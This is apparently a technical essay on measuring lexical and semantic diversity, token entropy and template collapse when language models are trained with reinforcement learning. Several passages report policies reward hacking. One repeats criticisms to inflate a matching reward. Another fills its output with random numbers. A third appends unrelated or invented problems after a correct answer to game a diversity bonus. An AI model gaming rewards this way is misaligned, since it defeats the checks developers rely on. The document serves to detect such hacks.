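Suppose the first 100 words of an answer contain 60 different words, a type-token ratio of 0.60. The full answer has 400 words, of which 160 are different, so its ratio is 0.40. The ratio falls even though the style has not changed, because any English text keeps reusing "the", "of" and the names of its subjects, and new words appear less often as it gets longer. A policy that learns to write longer answers will therefore seem to lose vocabulary even if its style stays the same.

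The news articles that Shaib and colleagues measured show the same effect in human writing. They computed each score on 500 full articles and again on just the first three sentences of each:

| | Mean words | Compression ratio | Sum of distinct-1 to distinct-4 | Self-repetition | MATTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full articles | 452 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 6.22 | 0.837 |
| First three sentences | 76 | 2.37 | 3.04 | 4.28 | 0.856 |

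The same journalists wrote the text in both rows, yet the longer version scores as less varied on every measure. MATTR changes least, as expected, because it uses a fixed window. Shaib and colleagues conclude that scores can't be meaningfully compared when lengths differ, and that length must be reported with the scores.

The simplest remedy is to truncate every text to the same length. When Shaib and colleagues cut all texts for each article to the length of the shortest one, the compression ratios of the two rows both became 2.27. They should match, since both rows now consist of much the same opening words.

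Truncation also changed the models' ranking. Of the six models whose news summaries they measured, StableLM wrote the longest summaries and had the highest compression ratio at full length (2.72). After truncation, its ratio fell to 2.39, while Llama-2's rose from 2.54 to 2.96, by far the highest. Llama-2 may have opened many summaries with the same stock phrase, which would take up more of a short excerpt than of a full text. If so, its truncated score reflects how it begins its summaries more than how it writes overall.

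Truncation can hide looping, which often starts late, when a model has finished answering or has got stuck. A policy whose 600-word answers loop from word 300 onwards can look normal in its first 200 words. Scoring the last 200 words separately is an easy way to catch this. It also helps to choose a cut-off that nearly all answers reach, because dropping the short ones would bias the sample. Shaib and colleagues call truncation impractical for leaderboards, since each new model with shorter outputs would force a recalculation of all the others' scores. This hardly matters in a single training run where developers have saved every checkpoint's outputs.

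Moving windows cover the whole text, but averaging their type-token ratios can obscure a repetitive loop. For example, a 1,000-word answer might have a ratio of 0.80 in its normal 50-word windows but end with 100 words that repeat one five-word sentence. The ratio inside the loop is 5/50 = 0.10, but the average over the 951 windows only falls to about 0.75. The lowest ratio is much more informative than the mean in this case, and recording it takes no extra measurement because every window's ratio is already calculated for the mean.

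### Which measures are redundant

Shaib and colleagues studied how many of these scores a researcher needs. They collected summaries by six instruction-tuned models from 2023, covering 500 articles from each of two news datasets, and correlated the scores with one another. The compression ratio correlated moderately to highly with the other n-gram measures, including MATTR and the sum of distinct-n ratios. The researchers consider it a sufficient substitute for all the type-token measures. It is also much faster than the pairwise measures, which they estimated would take between 48 and 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions.

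Self-repetition correlated only moderately with the other scores, and self-BLEU only weakly, so they recommend reporting both alongside the compression ratio. They add a compression ratio computed on part-of-speech tags, which picks up repeated sentence patterns even when the words differ. A variant of self-BLEU that uses BERTScore, a similarity score based on a neural network, barely varied between sources, and they advise against it.

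The recommendation to keep self-BLEU is less convincing than the rest. On one of the datasets, seven of the nine sets of texts (six from models, three from people) had a self-BLEU of 0.003 or less. A score that is almost always zero will correlate weakly with anything, so a weak correlation is poor evidence that self-BLEU adds information. Summaries of different articles share few long phrases. Repeated answers to one prompt overlap far more, so self-BLEU should be more useful there.

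They also report no difference in MATTR between human and model text on that dataset. But by their own criterion, a model's text should count as less diverse if it scores lower than a longer human text, and four of the six models in their table have a lower MATTR than the full articles. Their conclusion therefore seems too harsh on MATTR, which is still a sensible choice when lengths differ.

One of their smaller comparisons avoids the length problem. People wrote stories alone, with help from GPT-3, or with help from a later model tuned to follow instructions, and the average lengths were nearly equal, at 375, 372 and 370 words. The compression ratio rose from 2.90 to 2.94 to 3.06, and self-repetition and self-BLEU rose in the same order. The differences are small, however. A 5% change in the compression ratio may be real, but a modest change in length could easily produce or hide it.

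### Repetition during RL

Judges can fail to penalise repetition, and a policy can learn to exploit this. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to criticise pairs of answers and then choose the better one. Part of its reward depended on how closely its criticisms matched those written by people. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Its outputs became excessively long and the reward for matching rose, while the reward for choosing the right answer fell. The researchers then instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

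In an earlier version, the matching reward was recall, the share of the human criticisms that the model had also made. The model learned to produce a great many criticisms, which made matches more likely. Repetition measures would immediately catch the first hack, copying a paragraph, because it produces a very long repeated substring. They could easily miss the second, because the criticisms need not repeat one another. Length would be a better warning of that hack.

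In fiction the change can be more gradual. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training Qwen3-4B to write short stories. In the standard method, a judge scored each story against a fixed rubric. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve. In the paper's own method, a frozen copy of the starting model compared stories in pairs, one criterion at a time, and every 100 steps the training added a new criterion with half of the total weight.

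The starting model scored 11.51 on an n-gram repetition metric, where lower is better. Ordinary rubric rewards raised the score by 18% to 13.58, while the new method lowered it by 35% from the starting model's score to 7.52. Human annotators also preferred the less repetitive model's stories over those of the starting model 70.5% of the time.

These numbers are consistent with Motwani and colleagues' interpretation that the policy exploits a judge that doesn't penalize repeated phrases. But they don't report story lengths with the scores, so longer stories could explain some of the increase, and they don't report uncertainty intervals. The two methods also differ in both the pairwise comparisons and the changing criteria, and the repetition scores don't show which of these helped. The policy trained with ordinary rubric rewards still beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons judged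 by GPT-5.2, so more repetition doesn't mean that the stories were worse overall.

The check for repetition gave a reassuring result in one mathematics run. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without telling it which answers were correct. The reward depended only on whether the answer contained valid mathematics in the required box and on its length, and was highest at half the maximum length. Because this reward could easily encourage padding, the researchers tracked the longest repeated substring, as a share of the answer, on 500 competition problems. This share was high at the start, fell sharply within about 15 steps and then stayed stable. It followed the same pattern in a second run that rewarded correct answers. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 36.6% to 56.8% with the format and length reward, compared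 with 53.0% with the correctness reward.

The starting value was high mainly because of a formatting fault that made the untrained model print its answer box repeatedly, so this value is a poor baseline. If the share had fallen from 30% to 5% and later risen to 15%, a comparison with the starting model would still show an improvement, even though the policy had begun to loop. The lowest value reached during training is a better baseline in such cases.

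The reward in this run was also relatively safe, because it fell once answers passed the target length. Xin and colleagues also tried Chen and colleagues' length bonus, which keeps growing with length, and by step 54, 52.9% of answers were cut off at the limit. They report the substring check only for the safer reward and the correctness reward. Some repetition remained even with the safer reward. In one printed answer, the model finds $x = 0$, which the problem rules out, then writes that it will solve the equation again and repeats the same algebra. The researchers acknowledge that such repetition may exploit the length reward. A low average over 500 problems doesn't rule this out, so it is also worth recording the share of answers above some threshold, say 20%.

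All of these cases concern repetition within an answer. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most striking figures for repetition between outputs. It compares methods that rewrite a small collection of documents into a large training corpus. One method, SEAL, uses RL to reward the writing model according to how well a second model answers questions after training on its texts. On Wikipedia passages, SEAL's texts had a compression ratio of 19.25 and a self-repetition of 8.24, compared with 4.38 and 4.82 for texts produced by seven fixed prompts without RL. SEAL did better while the corpus was small, but at 120 million tokens it reached 74.2% accuracy on the questions, compared with 91.3% for the seven prompts, presumably because the second model had little left to learn from more SEAL texts of the same kind.

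Tang and colleagues call this diversity collapse and attribute it to RL, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL because it doesn't include the same generator with SEAL's single prompt before RL. Using one prompt instead of seven makes a difference even without RL. A prompt that asks for question-and-answer pairs had a ratio of 8.96 without RL, and one that asks for paraphrases had 5.13. RL very likely contributed to SEAL's ratio of 19, but how much is unknown. Self-BLEU was only 0.0058 for SEAL's texts and between 0.0010 and 0.0030 for the texts produced without RL. Such a low value for text that compresses nineteenfold suggests that absolute self-BLEU values mean little outside a single implementation.

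### Rare tokens that look like richness

Motwani and colleagues also found non-English tokens inserted in some stories from the run with ordinary rubric rewards. One printed story opens by saying how long a reporter had covered small-town oddities, but a string of foreign symbols appears in place of the length of time.

Vocabulary measures count each unique nonsense string as a new word. Adding five such strings to a 100-word passage with 60 different words raises the type-token ratio from 0.60 to 65/105 = 0.62. Distinct-n also rises, and the n-gram repetition rate falls. By these measures, the damaged story has a slightly richer vocabulary than the original.

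In a more extreme case, the entire output is junk. Mukherjee, in *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, an undated blog post, describes training a small model to write summaries as close as possible to 20 characters. The model ended up filling its 256-token limit with random numbers for every prompt. Mukherjee computed no vocabulary measures, but if the numbers are really random, few of them repeat, so the type-token ratio would be high. The compression ratio would also be similar to that of news prose. A digit takes 8 bits to store and carries at most 3.3 bits of information, so random digits compress by a factor of about 2.4 at best. The news summaries in Shaib and colleagues' comparison had ratios between 2.3 and 2.8.

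Detecting this kind of junk requires different measures. One can record the share of characters from a script the prompt doesn't require, and the share of words that appear neither in a dictionary nor in any output of the starting model. Names and technical terms also raise the second share, so the change in it matters more than its level. MATTR and distinct-n don't usually rise during RL, so a rise in either is reason to check which words are new.

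### Telling loops, narrow vocabulary and specialisation apart

A looping policy repeats whole phrases. A policy with a narrower vocabulary may never repeat a phrase, but it uses the same words each time, describing every plan as "robust" and every factor as "key". The clearest difference is in longer sequences. Looping raises repetition at every length, from single words to whole sentences, whereas a narrower vocabulary lowers distinct-1 and MATTR but leaves four-word sequences almost as varied as before.

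Healthy specialisation can look much like a narrower vocabulary. A policy trained to draft contracts should use "the tenant" throughout instead of inventing synonyms, and a policy trained on mathematics should carry an equation from line to line. These are the patterns to expect at equal length:

| Measure | Looping text | Narrower vocabulary | Rare or foreign tokens | Healthy specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
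| Type-token ratio, MATTR, MTLD | Sharp fall, worst in a few windows | Moderate fall throughout | Slight rise | Small fall that levels off |
| Distinct-n and n-gram repetition | More repetition at every $n$ | Distinct-1 falls, longer sequences change little | Slightly less repetition | The repeated sequences are technical terms and required phrases |
| Longest repeated substring | A large share of the answer | Little change | Little change | Short and stable, such as a restated formula |
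| Self-BLEU, self-repetition | Little change, unless answers share the looped phrase | Small rise | Little change | Rises with the required format, then stops |
| Compression ratio | Sharp rise | Modest rise | Slight fall or little change | Modest rise that levels off |

The last column still resembles the vocabulary column in several rows, so the measures alone are often not enough to distinguish the two. It helps to compare the policy's output with good human writing on the same task. Suppose the starting model's contract clauses have a MATTR of 0.80 and clauses by lawyers have 0.70. A policy that falls to 0.72 is getting closer to how lawyers write, while one that falls to 0.55 has become much more repetitive than they are.

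It also helps to list the four-word sequences whose frequency has risen most since the starting model. If the list consists of "the tenant shall pay" and "within thirty days of", the policy has learned how contracts are worded. In Xin and colleagues' run, the policy used words such as "check", "recall" and "however" much more often on hard problems, which would put phrases like "let me check this" near the top. Such phrases are padding unless a real check follows, and the researchers found that more of them did not necessarily mean better answers.

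## Semantic diversity among answers to one prompt

*Semantic diversity* is how much a set of answers differs in meaning, whatever the wording. "Turn off the water and replace the washer" and "shut the valve, then fit a new seal" have almost no words in common but describe the same repair, so a policy that alternates between such wordings can look varied on every measure of vocabulary. A drop in semantic diversity among repeated samples for one prompt is the most direct sign of mode collapse, although the usual ways of measuring it also give high scores to nonsense.

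### Three ways to measure it

The cheapest method uses an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Mean pairwise diversity* takes four steps:

1. Draw $K$ answers to each prompt from the policy.
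2. Embed every answer, giving the vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$.
3. Average the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers to the same prompt, and subtract the result from 1.
4. Average over prompts.

For a single prompt this gives

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Suppose four answers form two identical pairs, with zero similarity between the pairs. Of the six pairings, two have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of 0. The mean similarity is 1/3, so $D$ is 2/3.

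The *Vendi score* estimates how many different answers the set amounts to. It starts from the $K \times K$ matrix of similarities, with ones on the diagonal, and divides it by $K$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the resulting matrix add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score is 1 when all the answers are identical and $K$ when $K$ answers have no similarity to one another. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, so the entropy is $\ln 2$ and the Vendi score is 2.

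If there are four answers and every pair has a similarity of 1/3, $D$ is again 2/3, but the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the Vendi score is 3.46. Mean pairwise diversity can therefore be the same for two answers each given twice as for four answers that partly overlap.

A third method groups equivalent answers into clusters and counts the clusters. An entailment model, which predicts whether one statement follows from another, can identify equivalent answers by checking whether each follows from the other. A judge can also decide which answers are equivalent. The count is easier to interpret than an average of cosines, but it can depend on the order in which the answers are compared. For example, a lenient judge may match "visit Rome for the food and the art" with both "visit Rome for the food" and "visit Rome for the art", but not match those two with each other.

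Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, ran a small experiment in which the choice of diversity measure made a visible difference. They trained a model to recommend a city to visit, first with the reward alone and then with each of two diversity bonuses. One bonus was the average pairwise distance between embeddings. The other was based on the determinant of the similarity matrix, which is close to zero when any two answers are nearly the same. They drew 100 recommendations from each model. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts, assuming that answers naming the same city are identical and answers naming different cities have nothing in common.

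| Training | Cities named | Most frequent | Mean pairwise diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (GRPO) | 2 | Tokyo 97 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| Pairwise-distance bonus | 4 | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 | 0.63 | 3.0 |
| Determinant bonus | 11 | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19 | 0.71 | 4.6 |

With the pairwise bonus, 85 of the 100 answers named one of two cities. Two distant clusters are enough to produce a high average distance, so a third would have added little to the policy's reward. The number of cities nearly triples between the last two rows, while mean pairwise diversity rises by only 0.08. This is one prompt, but the weakness follows from the formula and will appear with other prompts.

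The same researchers also had GPT-4o-mini compare the diversity of two models' answers, and checked its judgments against people's on 18 prompts. People rated the model trained for diversity as more varied on 17 prompts, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 16. The researchers call the two sets of scores highly correlated, but their published scores correlate at only about 0.41. A judge like this seems able to tell which of two models is more varied overall, but much less able to tell on which prompts it is more varied.

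### What benchmarks have found

In early work on RL from human feedback, researchers in 2023 compared models after supervised fine-tuning and after RL on summarisation and instruction following. They measured two kinds of diversity. *Per-input diversity* is how much several outputs for the same input differ, averaged over inputs. *Across-input diversity* is how much outputs for different inputs differ, which reflects templates more than mode collapse. The researchers used n-grams to measure differences in form, embeddings for topic and an entailment model for logic. RL generalised better to new kinds of input than supervised fine-tuning, but significantly reduced diversity on a variety of these measures.

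Later benchmarks compare finished models. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on prompts that should get varied answers, and found much less diversity than among human writers. Larger models were often less diverse than smaller ones from the same family. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), NoveltyBench's developers annotated 1,100 pairs of outputs to help decide which answers are equivalent, and the diversity score is the number of equivalence classes among $k$ answers. A companion quality score assumes that the user asks for another answer with probability $p$ after each one. At $p = 0.8$, the user sees the fifth answer only 41% of the time, so variety late in the list counts for less.

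Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim that models give similar answers, in *Artificial Hivemind*. They asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment on twelve topics with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, collecting 9,000 responses. A language model then labelled what each of the 750 time metaphors compared time to.

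A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses and a weaver in 13.6%. The effective number of metaphors (the exponential of the entropy of the labels) was 6.2, in large part because 132 responses, most of them from five models, listed several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that used only one, the effective number was 1.86 and the river's share was 85.1%. These responses had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, but two equally common metaphors would give a similar effective number. Reports should therefore give the largest cluster's share alongside any effective number.

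So the answers are concentrated, even though "two clusters" describes the pattern badly. In 2,150 responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues shared, the river's share was even higher (90.2%) and weaving's was only 3.3%. Time was also a favourable topic for showing this concentration, because answers from the same model were more alike on time than on any of the other eleven topics.

### Reading the numbers

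For monitoring RL, the most useful result from Schaeffer and colleagues is that answers to one prompt can have high cosine similarity even when they express different ideas. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as convergence. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated prompts as their baseline, with a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers to one prompt easily exceed that baseline because they share a topic, vocabulary and format. Jiang and colleagues' own pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains. Without human answers to the same prompts, it is unclear how much of it is specific to models.

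A mean pairwise diversity of 0.3 can therefore mean that every answer contains a different idea. A fall from 0.30 to 0.20 would then be a third of the available range. The Vendi score shrinks in the same way. If ten answers contain ten different ideas but every pair has a similarity of 0.7, the score is only 3.2.

Other embedding models have different scales. Before using one, it makes sense to embed some paraphrases of a single answer and some answers that people consider different, to find the two ends of its scale. In a training run, the starting model's answers serve as a baseline, so the scale matters much less as long as the same embedding model processes both sets of answers.

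Measured diversity depends on the choice of statistic, even when the embeddings are fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues ran three standard clustering methods on their answers, which found 22–41, 6–17 and 4–23 clusters per topic across the twelve topics. Time was the least diverse topic by average similarity within a model but among the most diverse by effective rank, which measures how many directions the answers spread in but not how far. A few answers scattered thinly around the river answers were enough to give it a high effective rank. For mode collapse, how tightly the answers cluster matters more than how many directions they spread in.

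Sampling temperature changes measured diversity without any training. If a policy gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to 94% and 6%. The chance that two samples differ falls from 32% to 11%. RL can sharpen a distribution similarly, so it helps to sample the starting model and the RL checkpoint at several temperatures and plot quality against diversity, as Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues do. If the checkpoint recovers the starting model's diversity at a higher temperature with no loss of quality, RL had not removed the alternative answers.

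**The number of samples** $K$ affects some measures and not others. If a policy picks one of two unrelated answers by a fair coin toss, its mean pairwise diversity averages 1/2 for any $K$. (The earlier example gave 2/3 because its four samples split evenly; four samples can also split three to one or all agree.) The Vendi score averages about 1.75 with four samples and approaches 2 as $K$ grows. The number of clusters found also grows with $K$ and cannot exceed it. A comparison of two models should therefore use the same $K$ for both.

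**Length** can reduce measured diversity even if the content of the answers varies as much as before. As a rough model, suppose an embedding averages over an answer's sentences, and each sentence has a component from the shared topic and an equally large one of its own. Two one-sentence answers then have a similarity of 0.5. In four-sentence answers the individual components partly cancel, and the similarity rises to 0.8, so $D$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Some embedding models also ignore everything after the first few hundred tokens, so long answers with the same stock opening look alike. Comparing answers of similar length, or the same number of tokens from each, guards against the first problem, and embedding later passages separately helps with the second.

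### Incoherent answers count as diverse

Random text is unlikely to resemble any other answer, so a policy that sometimes produces it gets a higher diversity score. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues produced this effect when they tested their determinant bonus on instruction following. The bonus contains a term that keeps it from growing too steep when answers are similar. When they cut that term to a tenth of its usual size, distinct-4 rose from 0.69 to 0.96 and every other diversity measure they reported also rose, but the average score from their reward model fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

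In their comparison of methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the method with the most varied answers performed worst. This method, which gives extra reward for improbable correct answers, had a distinct-4 of 0.86, compared with 0.32 for plain GRPO. But it found a correct solution within ten attempts for only 80.4% of problems, compared with 87.9% for GRPO. Their own method had a distinct-4 of 0.42 and solved 91.2%. More diversity helped up to a point, but that point can't be identified from the diversity scores alone.

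The usual remedy is to count only the answers that pass a quality threshold. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call the result *effective semantic diversity* and argue that diversity without regard to quality has limited practical value. For example, suppose a model gives 16 answers before RL. Ten are incoherent, and each of these forms its own cluster. The other six are usable and fall into five clusters, so the raw count is 15 clusters. After RL, one answer is incoherent and the 15 usable ones fall into seven clusters, for a raw count of eight. The raw count has almost halved, but the number of different usable answers has risen from five to seven.

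Averaging pairwise diversity only over pairs of usable answers gives the highest possible score to a model with two usable answers that differ completely, however bad its other 14 answers are. Averaging over all pairs, and assigning zero diversity to any pair with an unusable answer, avoids this. The threshold for usability also has to come from something other than the training reward.

### When the reward includes diversity

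Some developers add a diversity term to the reward to prevent mode collapse. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues found that a policy can exploit this term. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K with a reward for the correct final answer plus their diversity bonus. The policy learned to solve the problem first, which earned the correctness reward, and then to append random or irrelevant text, which made its answers differ from one another. In one example, it correctly calculates that a girl has 110 coins, then starts on an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digits of powers of five.

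The researchers tried to close this loophole by multiplying the diversity bonus by the similarity between the answer and the prompt, so that off-topic text would earn less. The policy then appended text that looked relevant. In one answer, it computed how many hours a man named Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, then invented and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

Accuracy and embedding diversity can both look good in such a run. Counting the tokens after the final answer would reveal the hack, as would measuring diversity only in the text before that answer. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues instead replaced the answer check with a reward model that scores the whole response, and they report that the appended text disappeared. This closes the loophole but reintroduces the biases of a reward model, including any bias toward longer responses.

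In such a run, diversity measured with the same embeddings as the bonus is no longer independent evidence. A better check would be to remove the appended text and have a judge cluster the solutions. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues also report other measures, and they got similar results when they trained with different embedding models. This is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't test whether one embedding model would detect a policy that had learned to exploit another.

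### Token entropy

RL software can track a related quantity with almost no extra work, because the policy already computes the probability of every possible next token. The entropy at position $t$ is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v)$$

where $v$ ranges over the vocabulary. Averaging it over all the tokens in a batch gives the *token entropy*. It is zero when the policy is certain of every token.

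*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. This is equivalent to going from about 1.21 equally likely options per token to 1.07. The agent's attempts at each question became alike, so their rewards stopped differing and learning stalled. This is only one run, and the book interpolates its curve between logged values, so the curve can't show whether entropy fell before the rewards stopped differing.

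Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, explain why entropy tends to fall. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in an answer and lowers that of the alternatives. The policy mostly samples tokens that are already probable, so these updates make them even more probable. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, entropy ended at 0.015, compared with 0.88 when they used only tokens with zero or negative advantages. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UloRL*, attribute much of the fall to training on tokens in correct answers that the policy already predicts with at least 99% probability. Leaving these tokens out of training made entropy rise in three Qwen3 models.

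Low entropy doesn't reliably mean poor performance, however. Jin and colleagues measured the correlation between entropy and average accuracy over training. It ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark, and was below 0.1 on two of the mathematics benchmarks. Across 19 variants of the training method, final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88, while average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%.

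They don't emphasise it, but their table shows that runs that ended with low entropy solved fewer mathematics problems at least once in 64 attempts. The four runs that ended with an entropy below 0.02 solved between 67.7% and 71.3% of the problems, and the ten that ended above 0.1 solved between 72.0% and 75.8%. Average accuracy was about the same in both groups, so it misses this difference. The pattern is consistent with mode collapse, but the runs differ in many other ways, so entropy may not be the cause.

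Verma reports something similar from a later version of the search agent. Entropy fell gradually from about 0.73 towards 0.64, while accuracy on two sets of questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points. Verma takes this as evidence that a gradual decline can be productive. But these gains equal three and two questions on a 36-question test, which Verma calls too small for choosing between checkpoints in the same book.

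Token entropy also measures something different from semantic diversity. A policy that splits its probability between "buy" and "purchase" has high entropy at that word, but either choice gives the same meaning. Conversely, if the first word of a 200-token answer selects between two completely different plans at even odds, and the rest is fully determined, the average entropy is only $\ln 2/200$, or about 0.003, but the answers have a Vendi score close to 2. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two kinds of diversity differently. Jin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between entropy and the variety of n-grams, but they didn't test variety of meaning.

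Developers can also hold entropy at a chosen level, as Du and colleagues did by leaving out well-learned tokens only when entropy fell below a target. A flat entropy curve then shows that the control works, but the answers may still be converging on one idea. Rewarding entropy directly is a cruder control, and Verma found no stable setting for it. A small bonus didn't stop entropy from declining, and a large one taught the policy to produce incoherent noise.

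Token entropy takes little compute to monitor and is best used as a signal to investigate further. If it halves within a few dozen steps, that is a good time to sample 16 answers to each of a hundred prompts and measure the semantic diversity among each prompt's answers.

### When low diversity is harmless

On a question with one right answer, diversity should fall as the policy improves. If wrong answers always differ from one another, two samples give different final answers 75% of the time at 50% accuracy, but only about 10% of the time at 95% accuracy. This drop comes entirely from the gain in accuracy, so a diversity score averaged over a mathematics test provides little evidence about mode collapse.

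Low diversity among the solutions leading to that answer can be a problem, because a policy that always uses the same method will fail every attempt at a problem where that method doesn't work. One can check for this by measuring diversity on the correct solutions alone, as Karouzos and colleagues did, and by seeing whether pass@k is falling. Agreement on a wrong answer is worse. If 16 samples all contain the same mistake, taking the most common answer doesn't help, and the agreement may be mistaken for confidence.

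Some prompts call for varied answers even though any single answer is fine. One NoveltyBench prompt asks the model to roll a make-believe 20-sided die. A policy that always says 14 gives a valid answer each time, but its answers aren't random. The right amount of diversity is known here, because each face should come up 5% of the time. Bakery names and short stories have no such figure, so the best available guide is how several people answer the same prompt.

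It therefore helps to sort the evaluation prompts, before training, into those with one right answer, those with one answer but several methods, and open-ended ones, and to report diversity separately for each group. If diversity falls only in the first group and accuracy has risen, no action is needed. A fall in diversity on the open-ended prompts, with no improvement in the usable answers, is much stronger evidence of mode collapse.

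## Templates repeated across prompts

A policy can give varied answers to each prompt even when those answers depend little on the prompt. Suppose it has eight stock plans and picks one at random, whatever the task. Sixteen samples for one prompt will look varied, but the same eight plans will turn up for other prompts too. This policy would score well on every measure of semantic diversity among repeated samples. Wang, Gui and colleagues found this problem, called template collapse, in agents trained by RL. Detecting it requires comparing answers across prompts.

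### Variety within a prompt and between prompts

Let $X$ be the prompt and $Z$ the reasoning that the model writes in response. For an agent, $X$ is everything in the model's context at that point, including its earlier observations, actions and reasoning. The total variety of the reasoning over all prompts, $H(Z)$, splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning $Z$ varies across samples for the same prompt $X$. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. Token entropy tracks only $H(Z \mid X)$, so it can stay high while $I(X;Z)$ falls to zero.

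For example, take four equally common prompts. Before RL, the policy has two plans for each prompt and uses each half the time. With eight plans in total, $H(Z)$ is 3 bits, of which 1 bit is variety within a prompt and 2 bits are mutual information. After RL, the policy uses all eight plans equally often for every prompt. $H(Z)$ is still 3 bits, but all of it is variety within a prompt. A developer who monitored only within-prompt entropy would see it rise from 1 bit to 3 and might mistake this for healthy exploration.

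Wang and colleagues name the four combinations:

| | Reasoning depends on the prompt | Reasoning ignores the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Samples for one prompt vary | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Samples for one prompt are alike | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

Mode collapse covers the whole bottom row.

### Scoring each trace under every prompt

Nobody can compute $I(X;Z)$ exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from a training batch:

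1. Take $P$ prompts and $G$ reasoning traces for each.
2. Place each trace after every prompt in the batch, not just its own, and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the trace's tokens. For trace $k$ of prompt $i$ under prompt $j$, this gives $L_{i,k,j} = \log p(Z_{i,k} \mid X_j)$.
3. Check which prompt gives the trace its highest likelihood.
4. Report the share of traces for which it is their own prompt.

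This share is the *retrieval accuracy*. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, accuracy falls to chance, $1/P$, which is 1.56% for 64 prompts. The main experiments used batches of only 8 prompts, where chance is 12.5%, so an accuracy of 50% is weaker evidence than it would be with 64. Nearly identical prompts also limit accuracy, even for a policy that takes full account of each prompt. It therefore makes sense to test the checkpoint and the starting model on the same prompts.

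Wang and colleagues say that the test needs no additional inference pass. That seems inconsistent with step 2, because ordinary training doesn't use the likelihood of a trace under another prompt. With 8 prompts and 16 traces each, the test needs 1,024 likelihoods instead of 128. But scoring existing text is much faster than generating it, so a developer can run the test every few dozen training steps.

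Retrieval accuracy only records which prompt came first. A continuous measure also uses the margin. It compares the trace's log-likelihood per token under its own prompt (*matched*) with its log-likelihood per token under an even mixture of all the prompts (*marginal*):

$$\text{matched} - \text{marginal} = \frac{1}{|Z|}\left[L_{\text{own}} - \log\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} e^{L_j}\right]$$

where $|Z|$ is the trace's length in tokens. The estimate is the average over all traces.

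Suppose there are two prompts, and a ten-token trace has a log-likelihood of −10 under its own prompt and −30 under the other. Its matched score is −1 per token. The mixture's log-likelihood is $\log\frac{1}{2}(e^{-10}+e^{-30})$, or about −10.69. The marginal score is therefore about −1.069 per token, and the difference is about 0.069. If the trace has a log-likelihood of −10 under both prompts, the mixture's is also −10 and the difference is 0.

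The largest possible value depends on the length of the trace. The sum over prompts includes the trace's own prompt, so the mixture's likelihood is at least $1/P$ times the likelihood under that prompt. Taking logarithms gives

$$\text{matched} - \text{marginal} \;\le\; \frac{\log P}{|Z|}$$

For the ten-token trace this limit is $\ln 2/10 = 0.069$, which the example had already reached. With 8 prompts, the limit is 0.042 for traces of 50 tokens and 0.010 for traces of 200. If a policy learns to write longer reasoning and its traces grow from 50 to 200 tokens, the score can therefore fall fourfold even though every trace still matches its prompt perfectly. Shorter traces raise the limit, which can hide a real decline. Wang and colleagues also define a version that doesn't divide by length, whose limit is $\log P$ for every trace. Another version divides the per-token difference by the spread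 of the marginal scores, which steadies the curve but doesn't remove the effect of length.

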